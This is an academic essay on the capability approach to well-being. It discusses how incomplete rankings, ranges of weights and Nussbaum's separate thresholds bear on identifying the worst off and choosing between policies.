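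Their rule yields more conclusions, but its results depend on how many people are behind each weighting. If twelve of the twenty weightings come from people with similar views, those views will prevail. Ranking each pair of groups by a majority of weightings could also produce a cycle, like the one with the three pollutants. Counting how often a group appears in the bottom quarter avoids the cycle, but the choice of a quarter must also be justified.

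The same groups will rank at the bottom under different weightings if the weightings are similar or if disadvantages cluster, meaning that people who do badly in one functioning tend to do badly in others. If the clustering is strong enough, the same people will be worst off under almost any weights, so disagreement about the weights hardly matters.

Wolff and de-Shalit also suggest a shortcut. In interviews in Britain and Israel, they showed people fourteen categories of functioning, Nussbaum's ten and four of their own, and asked for the three most important. They had first let people name as many as they liked, but the lists were too long to be useful. Six categories stood out: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; affiliation; control over one's environment; and senses, imagination and thought. A government could look for clustering among these six alone. Wolff and de-Shalit concede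 that it would then miss people who do badly in several of the other eight, and that their sample was small.

Wolff and de-Shalit report British evidence on how strongly disadvantages cluster. Jonathan Bradshaw and Naomi Finch measured poverty in three ways: low income, lack of necessities and feeling poor. Between 17 and 20 per cent of people were poor on each measure, but only 5.7 per cent were poor on all three, while 33 per cent were poor on at least one. If the measures had been unrelated, less than 1 per cent would have been poor on all three, so there is clearly some clustering. But most people who were poor on any one measure were not poor on all of them. Health and affiliation might well overlap less than these three measures, which are all measures of the same problem.

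Flemish data also suggest that clustering does not remove the need for weights. Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, compared several weighting methods and found that the methods identified different groups as the worst off.

A high share of ranked pairs does not guarantee agreement about who is worst off either. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives of perfect health and perfect social relations but a lower income. They measured each person's well-being by the income at which the two lives would be equally good. Twenty-six per cent of respondents answered "Don't know" at some point, which left a range of possible incomes instead of one figure.

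If one person ranks above another whenever her range is higher at one end and no lower at the other, about 88 per cent of pairs are ranked. The remaining pairs matter a great deal for deciding whom to help, because fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth by the lower ends of the ranges were also in the bottom tenth by the upper ends. Nearly two thirds of the bottom tenth by the lower ends had answered "Don't know", and many were in this group because their ranges were wide. This group's average income was €1,606 a month, compared with €1,075 for the bottom tenth by the upper ends.

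Wolff and de-Shalit suggest that a society without clustering, where the bottom group changes with every weighting, may be reasonably equal, at least in rank order. They compare it to a decathlon. If changing the weights of the events kept changing the order of the athletes, we would conclude that the athletes were about equally good. But lives can be unranked without being close to equal. If one group in a society is starving and another is in prison, the weights may decide which group is worse off, but neither is doing tolerably well.

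### Disagreement about inequality

The intersection approach also works when people disagree about how much inequality matters, not just about the weights of dimensions. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) apply it to this disagreement in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, where they aggregate across people and take each person's level of well-being as given.

Suppose one policy would leave two people with well-being levels of 50 and 50, and another would leave them with 30 and 80. Someone who adds the levels prefers the second policy, by 110 to 100. Someone who adds the logarithms of the levels prefers the first, because adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the levels, and 50 × 50 is more than 30 × 80. With logarithms, a gain counts for less the better off its recipient is. If both methods are admissible, the two policies are unranked. A third policy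 that gives the two people 55 and 60 would rank above the second on either method.

Miyagishima and Yoshida do not start from a set of methods. They start from conditions on the ranking itself, which may be incomplete:

- It is continuous.
- It improves when someone gains and nobody loses.
- It favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people.
- It does not depend on people whom a choice leaves unaffected.

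They show that these conditions lead to a ranking based on a set of functions. Each function assigns a value to every person's well-being and adds up the values. Further gains to a person never count for more as that person becomes better off. The ranking includes only the comparisons on which all the functions agree.

Sen recommends ranges of weights as a sensible way to proceed, and this result strengthens the case for them over other kinds of incomplete ranking. Miyagishima and Yoshida show that, for aggregation across people, anyone who accepts their conditions but does not insist on ranking every pair is already using a version of Sen's rule. However, their conditions do not determine which functions belong in the set, just as Sen's rule does not determine the limits on the weights. The result also cannot be applied to A and B until someone has found a measure of each person's well-being.

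### Who sets the limits?

Someone has to decide which weights are admissible. Seth and McGillivray complain that earlier tests of rankings gave too little guidance on this. Their own method assumes that people have agreed on the lowest and highest acceptable weights. They argue for excluding the most extreme weights because there is no point in measuring several dimensions if one gets all the weight. This argument rules out a weight of one for health, but it does not help a panel choose between a minimum of 0.3 and a minimum of 0.45.

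A small change in the limits can decide whether two lives are ranked. A beats B whenever the weight of health is more than 0.25 plus half the weight of education. If the weight of education can be as high as 0.3, A is certain to beat B only when the weight of health is above 0.4. So A ranks above B if the minimum weight for health is 0.41, but the pair is unranked if the minimum is 0.39. It is hard to believe that anyone's values are precise enough to distinguish these two limits, and the reason for using ranges was to avoid needing such precision.

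The objection is a good one, but a wrong limit does less damage than a wrong exact weight. Suppose education has a weight of exactly 0.3. Changing the weight of health from 0.41 to 0.39 then turns a lead of 0.4 for A into a lead of 0.4 for B. If 0.41 and 0.39 are instead minimum weights for health, the same change leaves the two lives unranked rather than putting B ahead. To rank B above A, the panel would also have to lower the maximum for health, to below 0.35 if education's weight may be as low as 0.2. The panel may still regret losing the ranking if it has to choose between the two lives, though Sen sees nothing embarrassing in such gaps.

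A panel that cannot agree on the limits could apply the intersection approach again and admit every weighting that any member accepts. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) examines, for rankings of risky options, the condition that society should not rank two options if no individual can compare them. This method satisfies that condition, because if every member accepts some weightings that favour A and some that favour B, the panel also admits both kinds and does not rank A against B. But each new member can widen the limits and never narrow them, so one member with extreme views could leave the panel able to rank few pairs beyond those that dominance already ranks.

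The panel could instead report how far the weights can move before a ranking changes. Foster and colleagues start from a chosen set of weights and consider wider and wider ranges around it. If the panel starts from equal weights and shifts weight to health equally from the other two dimensions, B stays ahead of A until health has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each. Readers can then judge whether 0.4 is a reasonable weight for health, and the panel does not have to set a limit.

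This works well for one pair of lives, but a government comparing fifty groups has 1,225 pairs. Even if it published a tipping point for each pair, the treasury would still have to decide which groups to help first.

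## Why Sen leaves the ranking incomplete, and how to choose without a full ranking

Sen thinks a treasury comparing fifty groups without agreed weights would often be wrong to keep arguing until it has ranked every pair. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he gives a "fundamental" reason for accepting an incomplete ranking, which concerns the idea of well-being, and a "pragmatic" one, which concerns the need to act.

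### The fundamental and the pragmatic reason

In *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, Bellanca and Biggeri (2013) argue that Sen's fundamental reason for leaving the ranking incomplete is that human judgements about complex alternatives are ambiguous. Life A again scores 90 for health, 40 for education and 50 for affiliation, and life B scores 60, 70 and 60.

1. Well-being is an ambiguous idea. Someone can understand it, know all about A and B, and still lack sufficient reason to put either life first or to call them equal.
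2. A precise account of an ambiguous idea should preserve the ambiguity.
3. A complete ordering gives a definite answer for every pair of lives.
4. So a complete ordering misdescribes well-being.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, supports something like the first premise with a harsher example. Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism, can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen believes that Ashraf may reason as far as reasoning will go and still be unable to say that either outcome is at least as good as the other. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria.

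Things with no common unit are often easy to rank, so the lack of one isn't what makes it hard to choose between a city and a thousand lives. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without a common unit. In another of his examples, a person decides without much difficulty whether an operation or a trip abroad would be more valuable to her. Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, quotes an earlier remark of Sen's that capabilities are non-commensurable because they are "irreducibly diverse". That remark could easily be mistaken for his reason for leaving the ranking incomplete.

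The second premise is easier to resist. The word "adult" is vague, but the law still sets a voting age of 18, and people understand that lawmakers chose this age rather than discovered when maturity begins. A government could choose exact weights in the same way. The fundamental reason implies that the resulting index would be partly a stipulation, but it could still be useful. Chamberlain similarly holds that measures that always produce a complete ranking don't fit Sen's concept of capabilities but can still serve as rough guides for limited purposes, such as identifying poverty.

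Sen's pragmatic reason for leaving the ranking incomplete is that people agree about some comparisons long before they agree about all of them. Many decisions depend only on the comparisons they agree about, and waiting for agreement on the rest leaves people hungry or ill. This reason should appeal even to someone who thinks the true ranking is complete. For example, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets more room afterwards than Wollstonecraft liked, but they didn't have to settle that before supporting abolition. Miyagishima and Yoshida apply the same reasoning to climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

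Slavery is a favourable example because the decision was between two options that both of them could rank. A treasury dividing money between clinics and schools may face comparisons that the incomplete ranking leaves unresolved, and the pragmatic reason doesn't help with those.

The two reasons also call for different responses to a gap in the ranking. Sen calls a gap tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if the reasoning concludes that the options can't be ranked. It makes sense to keep working on a tentative gap, but more work won't close an assertive one. Sen warns, though, that this is no excuse for giving up early.

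### Public reasoning about lists and weights

Sen also argues, in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), that lists and weights depend on the purpose of an assessment and that choosing them requires public discussion. He gives three considerations in support in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005).

Which capabilities to list depends on the purpose. A study of hunger needs a shorter list than a study of a country's social achievements. When Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen in 1989 to help with a general index of development, they settled for a very short list that available statistics could cover.

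Priorities also depend on circumstances. Being well nourished may deserve priority while people are dying of hunger, and shelter may deserve more weight where people are fed but sleep in the open. In India in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary education. Since the internet arrived, being able to communicate across the country has also become important.

Finally, discussion changes what people understand. Sen credits feminist economics with drawing attention to freedoms that hardly anyone had recognised before, such as freedom from traditional family roles. A theorist who fixes the list permanently gives every missing item a weight of zero, regardless of what people learn later.

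These considerations support different conclusions. The case of food and shelter counts against constant weights and strict priority, but not against a complete index, since an index can let the rate of exchange vary with the scores, as the geometric mean does. Differences of purpose would justify several indices, and experts could build all of them. The case for giving the public a role rests only on the point about learning from discussion and on Sen's belief that a list "emanating entirely from pure theory" denies people a say in what matters to them.

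Sen's idea of public reasoning requires a claim to survive open and informed discussion, not just to match prevailing opinion. The discussion should include people from outside the society, who may notice local prejudices. A regime that imprisons its critics can't appeal to the apparent agreement of everyone else.

Jansson (2016) complains in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen says little about who should deliberate, where, or on whose initiative. She also argues that the procedure is less neutral than it looks. If public reasoning is valuable before anyone has reasoned about it, then so are the capabilities people need to take part in it. That seems right, and it means that education and free speech belong on the list before the discussion starts. But it doesn't settle how much weight they should get relative to health.

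### Is freedom too indeterminate to ground justice?

Nussbaum thinks Sen leaves too much to discussion. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) objects that a society can't simply promote freedom, because freedoms conflict. The freedom of the rich to make large campaign donations makes everybody else's vote worth less, and a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air. Like Robeyns, she adds that some freedoms are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and that others are bad.

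How strongly people feel about a freedom does not show how much it matters for justice. Nussbaum observes that motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. A theory of justice therefore has to specify which freedoms are entitlements. If it specifies only that all citizens are entitled to freedom, nobody can use it to judge whether a society is just.

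Nussbaum reports that Sen answered, at a discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, just as male strength is good although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum replies, convincingly, that a freedom to discriminate by race is itself unjust, so it makes little sense to call it good in itself and bad only in use.

In his 2005 paper, Sen says that he has nothing against lists and often makes them, and he calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for specifying minimal rights against deprivation. He rejects a single list that serves every purpose and that no discussion can change. Nussbaum describes her own list as open to revision, so their positions are closer than the dispute suggests.

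Sen and Nussbaum still disagree about what unsolicited judgments a philosopher may make about a country. If a nation denies girls an education, Nussbaum wants to say that this is wrong, whatever its citizens have concluded in public debate. Sen can say so too if the denial would not survive open scrutiny, but unlike Nussbaum, he has to predict how that scrutiny would turn out.

Nussbaum's objection is about which freedoms belong on the list, and settling the list would still leave the weights open.

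### Four explanations of an unranked pair

A and B were unranked under the wide limits on the weights. An unranked pair need not be a tie, as the earlier lives scored out of ten showed. Philosophers call the reasoning for this the small-improvement argument. Let A-plus be a slightly better version of A, at (91, 41, 51).

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A-plus is better than A.
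3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

The weight ranges fit this pattern. A-plus leads B by 11 points when health has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, but trails by 4 when health has 0.3 and the others have 0.35 each. Bellanca and Biggeri give a more everyday example. Someone feels indifferent between a flat in New York and either of two flats in Boston, but prefers one of the Boston flats to the other. If the New York flat were really tied with both Boston flats, the Boston flats would also be tied with each other.

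If A and B are not tied, something else must explain why neither ranks above the other. There are at least four explanations.

**Missing knowledge.** Perhaps one life is better and nobody can tell which. Premises 1 and 3 would then be unjustified, because failing to see that A is better doesn't show that it isn't. More information can settle which life is better if the missing knowledge is factual, such as whether B's poor health will get worse. If people don't know what the right weights are, they need reflection more than data. Sen adds that the facts may not be available when the decision is due, especially if they concern the future.

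**Disagreement** can leave a panel's shared ranking incomplete even when each member has exact weights and a complete ranking. More information can help when members disagree about facts, such as how much schooling improves health later in life, but it can't be relied on to resolve a disagreement about values. The panel can always vote, but that ends the discussion without producing agreement.

The philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some acceptable ways of making it precise put A ahead and others put B ahead, so it is neither true nor false that A is better. Premises 1 and 3 are then indeterminate as well. The intersection approach suits this view because each admissible weighting is one way of making "better" precise, and a ranking is definitely true if it holds under all of them. Mozaffar Qizilbash gives a similar analysis of "poor", which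 is vague about both which dimensions count and where the cut-offs lie.

More information about A and B would not remove vagueness, though a council could stipulate a more precise meaning. In the earlier example, A beats B if the minimum weight for health is 0.41 but not if it is 0.39. If "admissible" is vague too, there is no exact minimum, and the panel should treat rankings that depend on such a small difference as doubtful.

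**Parity.** Ruth Chang accepts all the premises and concludes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her argument can be adapted to the three lives. B dominates C, so it is clearly better. C can be turned into A through a series of tiny improvements, each in one dimension. Chang holds that no such step could make a life that is comparable with B incomparable with it, so A must also be comparable with B. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, they are on a par.

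The premise about tiny steps resembles the one in the paradox of the heap, that removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A defender of vagueness will say that the premise fails at some step, though no definite one. If Chang is right, more information won't help us rank one option above the other, because the two are on a par.

Sen's position is hard to place among these. The ambiguity he appeals to in 1992 sounds like vagueness. In *Reason and Justice*, however, he says that every comparison in an incomplete ranking can have a definite answer, because for an unranked pair "x is at least as good as y" is false in both directions. That fits parity or incomparability better than vagueness. For someone who has to choose, it matters more whether the gap in the ranking will close with time. A council waiting for a medical report on B has a reason to delay, but if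 A and B are on a par, it would only lose time by waiting.

### Choosing a maximal option

An option is best, or optimal, if it is at least as good as every alternative. It is maximal if no alternative is better. With a complete ranking, the best options and the maximal options are the same, but they can differ when some pairs are unranked. Among lives A, B and C, none is best, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. A and B are both maximal, but C is not, because both are better than C. Someone may therefore choose A or B, but not C.

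Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. He prefers to suppose that the donkey couldn't work out which haystack was better and refused to eat until it had. He finds the more common reading, that the donkey was indifferent, unfair to it, because an indifferent donkey would have lost nothing by taking either haystack. Either haystack was better than starving, so both were maximal and starving was not.

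A council makes the donkey's mistake if it can't decide between a clinic that would give residents life A and a school that would give them life B, so it lets the funding lapse and leaves them with C. Doing nothing is also an option, and the council has to compare it with the other two. An incomplete ranking is therefore not a general reason to keep the status quo.

Bellanca and Biggeri think Sen makes such choices seem too easy. In their version of the story, an exhausted donkey needs both oats and water but has the strength to reach only one, so it will die whichever it chooses. They believe the choices people care about most are often dilemmas like this, where each option means losing something essential and no ranking is available. They also describe a mother who can afford music lessons for only one of her equally musical twin daughters. She could toss a coin, but she wants a reason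 for her choice because it reflects who she is.

This describes such choices fairly, but it doesn't refute the rule. The mother still shouldn't pay for lessons that neither girl wants. Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't determine which maximal option to take, but his rule lacks an account of how to make the remaining choice decently. A public body might owe the losing side a lottery, a promise of priority next time, or at least an acknowledgement of what it has lost.

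### Does every choice reveal a weight?

A sceptical economist may reply that any choice between two unranked options ranks them. If the council builds the clinic, it chooses A's extra health over B's extra education and affiliation. The economist would say this shows that the council gives health at least the weight at which A and B would tie, so it might as well publish its weights.

The objection assumes that people choose only options they rank at least as high as every alternative, which Sen denies. Someone who picks a maximal option is committed to the claim that nothing available is better, which is weaker than claiming that the option is at least as good as everything else. So Ashraf can save Nineveh without believing that its survival is worth a thousand lives.

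A second choice can distinguish an incomplete ranking from one based on fixed weights. Suppose the council picks A over B this year and B over A-plus next year. No fixed positive weights fit both decisions, because the first requires A to score at least as high as B, the second requires B to score at least as high as A-plus, and A-plus always scores higher than A. A council with an incomplete ranking can make both decisions, so an observer who infers weights from the first would wrongly predict that the council will pick A-plus in the second.

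The objection does have some force against a long run of choices. If a government faces a hundred unranked pairs of health and school programs and picks health every time, the people who needed schools are as badly off as if it had deliberately given health more weight. Even if the government never ranked health higher, it has followed a consistent policy, which the public can reasonably ask it to defend.

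### Losing by a series of swaps

Someone who is free to pick A one year and B the next can end up worse off through a series of permissible swaps. Suppose she has life A and swaps it for B, which is permissible because the two are unranked. She is then offered A-minus, at (88, 39, 49), in exchange for B. With 0.6 of the weight on health and 0.2 on each of the others, A-minus scores 70.4 and B scores 62. With 0.3 on health and 0.35 on each of the others, A-minus scores 57.2 and B scores 63.5. This pair is therefore unranked too, and she may swap again. If she does, she has less health, education and affiliation than she started with.

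Governments could do the same. One government might close clinics to pay for schools, and the next might close schools to reopen the clinics, with each reorganisation wasting some money. Every step may be defensible, but the country ends up with a worse version of the services it had before.

Someone who ranks lives by an index with fixed weights and never accepts a lower score can't be led from A to A-minus in this way. She would swap A for B only if B scored at least as high as A, and B for A-minus only if A-minus scored at least as high as B. A-minus would then have to score at least as high as A, which is impossible. The narrow limits on the weights would also have prevented this, because A scores higher than B under every weighting within them and she would have refused the first swap.

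Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, discusses a consistency test from the economist Kotaro Suzumura that is weaker than requiring a transitive ordering. It rules out any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The incomplete ranking of these three lives passes because it contains only one comparison, that A is better than A-minus. The loss comes from choosing one step at a time, not from the ranking itself, and the proposed remedies all add a rule about how earlier or later choices should count.

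**Planning ahead.** Someone who knows that both offers are coming can compare where each plan would leave her. A plan that ends at A-minus is not maximal, because she could have stayed at A. But she has to foresee the offers and then keep to her plan, because B and A-minus will still be unranked when the second offer arrives. This is a problem for governments, which often fail to keep to their predecessors' plans.

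**Remembering what one gave up.** She could refuse anything worse than an option she has already given up. This blocks A-minus and allows everything else. It can also seem odd, because it makes her past matter. If two people with life B and the same values are both offered A-minus, only the one who never had A may accept.

**Staying put.** The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people with incomplete preferences keep what they have unless something better comes along. Someone who has A and can't rank it against B would therefore refuse to swap. Under this rule, the outcome depends heavily on where people start, since they keep whichever of A or B they begin with. They can also miss real improvements. If A-plus is better than A but available only to people who already have B, someone who stays at A never gets it.

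She could treat her first choice as a commitment that helps settle the weights. Having chosen B over A, she would discard every weighting that puts A ahead, and B would then beat A-minus under all the weightings that remain. But this concedes much to the economist who said that choices reveal weights, except that her choices would now create the weights. A more or less arbitrary first choice would also constrain every later decision.

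For a public body, taking account of the options it has already given up seems the least demanding remedy. It requires good records, but not foresight, exact weights or a bias towards the present arrangement. The oddity of letting past choices affect present ones is also easier to accept for an institution, which has to answer for the whole series of its decisions.

### Too little guidance?

Early critics made a more practical complaint. In a 1986 review, the political philosopher Charles Beitz pointed out that capabilities are not all equally significant. Being able to move about matters in a different way from being able to play basketball, and an approach that compares people's capabilities has to explain the difference. The economist Robert Sugden, reviewing *Inequality Reexamined* in 1993, doubted that the framework could compete with real income and cost-benefit analysis as a working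 method, because it had a long list of functionings, reasonable people disagreed about the good life, and nobody had solved the problem of valuing sets of options.

Sen replies in the 2005 paper that the need for explicit valuation is an advantage, because a mechanical formula lets people avoid discussing their values. This is a good answer to anyone who would use income instead, since income weights goods by market prices, which no one has defended as a measure of well-being. It is less helpful to an official who accepts that the weights need discussion but has to set a budget by a deadline.

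The more options remain maximal, the less guidance the official gets, and dominance alone may leave many. If fifty projects have independent scores in three dimensions, about eleven are undominated on average. With ten dimensions, the chance that one given project dominates another is 1 in 1,024, so on average at least 47 of the fifty are undominated. Real scores are usually correlated, which shortens the list, but an official whose list is still long needs some limits on the weights.

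Public reasoning is supposed to set those limits by discarding weightings that nobody can defend. Jansson reports that Sugden later asked why people should need a reason to value what they value. That is a reasonable question for a liberal, but if nobody has to give reasons, every weighting that anyone holds is admissible. The official then has even less guidance and could be left choosing among nearly all of the fifty projects.

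## Nussbaum's separate thresholds and tragic choices

Before comparing the fifty projects, Nussbaum would ask who is below the minimum in any of the ten central capabilities and whether a project would bring them up to it.

### Why a surplus cannot fill a gap

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum argues roughly as follows:

1. The central capabilities differ in quality, so more of one does not provide what another provides.
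2. Justice entitles every person to each of them, up to a threshold.
3. So if someone is below the threshold in one capability, no amount of the others settles what her government owes her.

Constitutional rights already work like this. If a government violates a woman's religious freedom, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and safe. Nussbaum complains in ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007) that many accounts of poverty create the illusion that people with enough of one thing, such as income, are all right.

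The rule also applies between people. Nussbaum treats each person as an end, so one citizen's surplus can't make up for another's shortfall. She notes that many poor residents of the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in its development although they gain little from it, but this pride doesn't compensate for what they lack.

The difference in quality can't support this conclusion alone, because people exchange very different things all the time. The entitlement blocks the exchange. An employer who owes workers both a wage and a guard on the machine can't leave off the guard and pay them more, even if everyone agrees on how much money would compensate for a lost finger. Stein (2009), a utilitarian critic, points out in *Nussbaum* that the ban on trade-offs also applies within a single capability. One person's excellent health can't make up for another's lack of basic care, although both are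 health. The difference in quality does explain why each shortfall needs its own remedy; for example, money won't restore anyone's freedom of worship.

The ban also applies in only one direction. Nussbaum says a society should not give up emotional health to get a great deal of employment opportunity. But as Stein observes, she has to accept the opposite trade when people have more than enough emotional health and too few chances to work.

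### Judgement instead of calculation

Nussbaum's distrust of formulas goes back to Aristotle. Chamberlain traces both her version of the approach and Sen's to Aristotle's account of living well, in which people who have gained practical wisdom from the right kinds of experience are the best judges of which activities make a life flourish. Aristotle illustrates the difference between judging and calculating with an athlete's diet. If ten pounds of food are too much and two pounds too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six.

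Nussbaum's earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness* gives another reason to expect losses that reasoning cannot remove. *The fragility of rightness* (van Domselaar, 2014) recounts that Nussbaum sides there with Aristotle and the Greek tragedians against Plato, who hoped that reason could make a life secure. In her view, anyone who cares about children, friends or politics is vulnerable to luck, and sometimes has to violate one value to honour another. A formula might still pick the right option in such a case, but it would not reduce the loss.

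Government decisions based on practical wisdom are hard for citizens to check. If an official justifies closing a school only by citing her experience, parents have nothing to check. Nussbaum's thresholds reduce this problem because they are public, and parents can see whether their children are below them.

### A test without a total

Nussbaum holds that a society falls short of full justice, "whatever its level of opulence", if it doesn't guarantee all its citizens all ten capabilities at some appropriate threshold level.

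A person's capability set has to contain a life that reaches all the thresholds together. Being able to reach each one separately isn't enough, as with the single parent who could feed her family or look after her children properly, but not both.

Let Sᵢ be the capability set of person i, and let t₁ to tₘ be the thresholds in the m dimensions. Then:

a society passes if and only if, for every person i, Sᵢ contains a combination (x₁, …, xₘ) with xⱼ ≥ tⱼ in every dimension j.

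Suppose a society has three members, each with only one life open to her, and the threshold is 50 in each of health, education and affiliation. Life A, at (90, 40, 50), falls short in education, and raising its health score to 100 would not change that. Life B, at (60, 70, 60), is above every threshold. Life C, at (50, 35, 45), falls short in education and affiliation. The society fails, and it would still fail if only one member fell short.

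Like dominance, the test doesn't depend on how analysts scale the scores. If the doctor replaces the health score h with h²/100, the health threshold moves from 50 to 25 and the same people reach it. Researchers could even use the test for affiliation when they know only the order of the levels, as long as they can say which level is enough. They couldn't calculate an index based on the worst score from that information.

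For some capabilities, what counts as enough depends on what other people have. Nussbaum thinks that giving women half as many votes as men would insult them however much influence those votes carried, so the threshold is an equal vote. She also thinks the threshold for religious freedom is equality, and suspects the same may be true of schooling. But a decent home may be enough even if other people's homes are bigger.

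### What the test leaves open

Every existing country fails. Nussbaum (2015), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, says that no nation fully meets the demands of her list. The test therefore can't distinguish a country where a few hundred children lack a decent school from one where half the population goes hungry. Dominance can rank some failing countries, since one may do better than another in every capability. But if one has better schools and the other has safer streets, Nussbaum gives no way to say which is further from justice. (Poverty measures that use cut-offs do rank such cases, but they need weights to combine the shortfalls.)

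The test also doesn't determine whom a government should help first, even within one capability. Stein imagines a choice between helping Ana, Ben, or both Carla and Dev (names added), all of whom would otherwise die before the end of a normal lifespan.

| Who gets help | Years short of a normal lifespan without help | Years short with help | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 20 |
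| Ben | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Carla and Dev | 2 each | 0 | 4 |

A government that wants the largest gain will help Ana. One that gives priority to whoever is worst off will help Ben, and one that wants as many people as possible above the threshold will help Carla and Dev. Nussbaum doesn't choose between these principles. Stein quotes her view, from *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), that what a nation should do when it can't secure all the capabilities is "a purely practical question", because it is already settled that the nation has fallen short of justice.

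Stein objects that choosing who gets a scarce organ transplant is a question of justice, and he is right. If a hospital gave the organ to the surgeon's cousin, the other patients could rightly complain that this was unfair, and the hospital could not answer them by saying that the society had already failed them all.

Nussbaum also leaves open how to compare lives above the thresholds. If three capabilities each have a threshold of 50, lives with scores of (90, 60, 60) and (60, 90, 60) both meet all three, and she doesn't rank them. Someone who accepts her thresholds could also require strict equality, or adopt John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off.

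Nussbaum has a better reason for not ranking those two lives. She is a political liberal, meaning that she wants principles that people with different religions and philosophies can all accept, and ranking the lives would mean taking sides between their ideals. She has no comparable reason for saying nothing about people who have too little.

### The obvious question and the tragic question

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions about a choice. The obvious question is what to do, and the tragic question is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps answer the obvious question, but it often hides the tragic one by suggesting that the obvious question is the only one.

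In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles has to choose between killing his own brother and letting the whole city perish. Nussbaum thinks the destruction of the city is clearly worse, so he has an answer to the obvious question of what to do, but killing his brother is still a horrible wrong. Sen connects tragic choices with incomplete rankings. Nussbaum uses the case to argue that he is mistaken if he means that nobody can rank the options in a tragic choice.

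Conversely, someone deciding between two good careers may be unable to rank them, yet wrong nobody by taking either. So we can't tell whether a choice is tragic from whether the ranking is complete, and even an index with perfect weights would settle only the obvious question.

On Nussbaum's view, people whose entitlements are violated have suffered something that nobody in a just society would have to bear, so they still have a claim on the government after it has chosen the best option. A cost-benefit analyst could count the violation as a very large cost, but once the benefits exceeded that cost, the project would pass and the analysis would end without addressing the claim. Nussbaum's tragic question partly explains what the chooser owes the losing side, which Sen's rule for choosing a maximal option does not cover.

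### Children's work and the midday meal

Nussbaum's main example of a tragic choice comes from India. Poor parents in Gujarat may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family can't survive without the children's wages. An economist would naturally ask how to trade off schooling against income. Nussbaum says that the parents wrong someone whatever they choose, and that the government should ask how to free them from the choice.

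The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal that was worth more than the wages the children lost. Nussbaum credits the programme with virtually wiping out illiteracy there. She later specified that Tamil Nadu had pioneered the meal and Kerala had adopted it. From 2001, India's Supreme Court ordered all schools to serve the meal, with guidelines for calories and protein.

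Kerala's school lunches are a good example of what the tragic question can achieve. An analyst who looked only for the right rate of exchange between wages and schooling might never have thought of them. The example is weaker evidence of the lunches' own effect, because Kerala also changed its school hours, and Nussbaum does not compare it with similar places that made neither change.

The meal moved the trade-off from the family's budget to the state's, where officials had to find the money for food. That was a great improvement if the money came from people who had plenty, but much less of one if it came from clinics for the ill.

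Nussbaum is optimistic that governments can usually find such solutions, and she regards a conflict between capabilities as a sign that a society has gone wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought tragedy was a permanent part of political life, and she accused him of offering "a recipe for social lassitude". Van Domselaar replies that some conflicts would remain even in a society that did everything Nussbaum asks, because of the limits of technology, time and human nature. For example, when two patients need the only available liver, better institutions might have provided a second one, but they can't guarantee that there will always be enough. Nussbaum's advice is sound for conflicts that policy can prevent, but governments still have to make a choice in the others, such as which patient gets the liver.

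### Setting priorities without a score

Nussbaum does offer some help in deciding what to do first. She takes two ideas from Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage*. A fertile functioning is one that tends to promote others, and a corrosive disadvantage is one that tends to cause others. (She complains that they don't make clear whether the benefit comes from the functioning or from the capability.)

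Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. Vasanti's brothers lent her money, but they could demand it back or turn her out of the house at any time. A loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed Indian women, gave her more security. It protected her from having to return to her husband and helped her work, take part in politics and make friends. Access to credit was therefore a fertile capability for her. Domestic violence had been a corrosive disadvantage that harmed her health, emotions and relationships.

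The 2015 paper turns this into a rule: if there are two ways of promoting a capability, a government should prefer the one that also promotes others. This is dominance applied to policies, so it needs no weights. Suppose 100 women are below the thresholds for health, safety and work. A clinic would bring 40 of them up to the threshold for health. A loan scheme would also bring 40 up to the threshold for health, as well as 30 up to the threshold for safety and 20 up to the threshold for work, so it is better.

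But the loan scheme might improve the health of only 30 women. The government would then have to decide whether 10 women's health matters more than 30 women's safety and 20 women's work. Most people would probably still choose the loans, but they would be weighing one capability against another. Fertility removes the need for weights only if the loans eventually bring health up to the same level too, and even then someone would be ill in the meantime.

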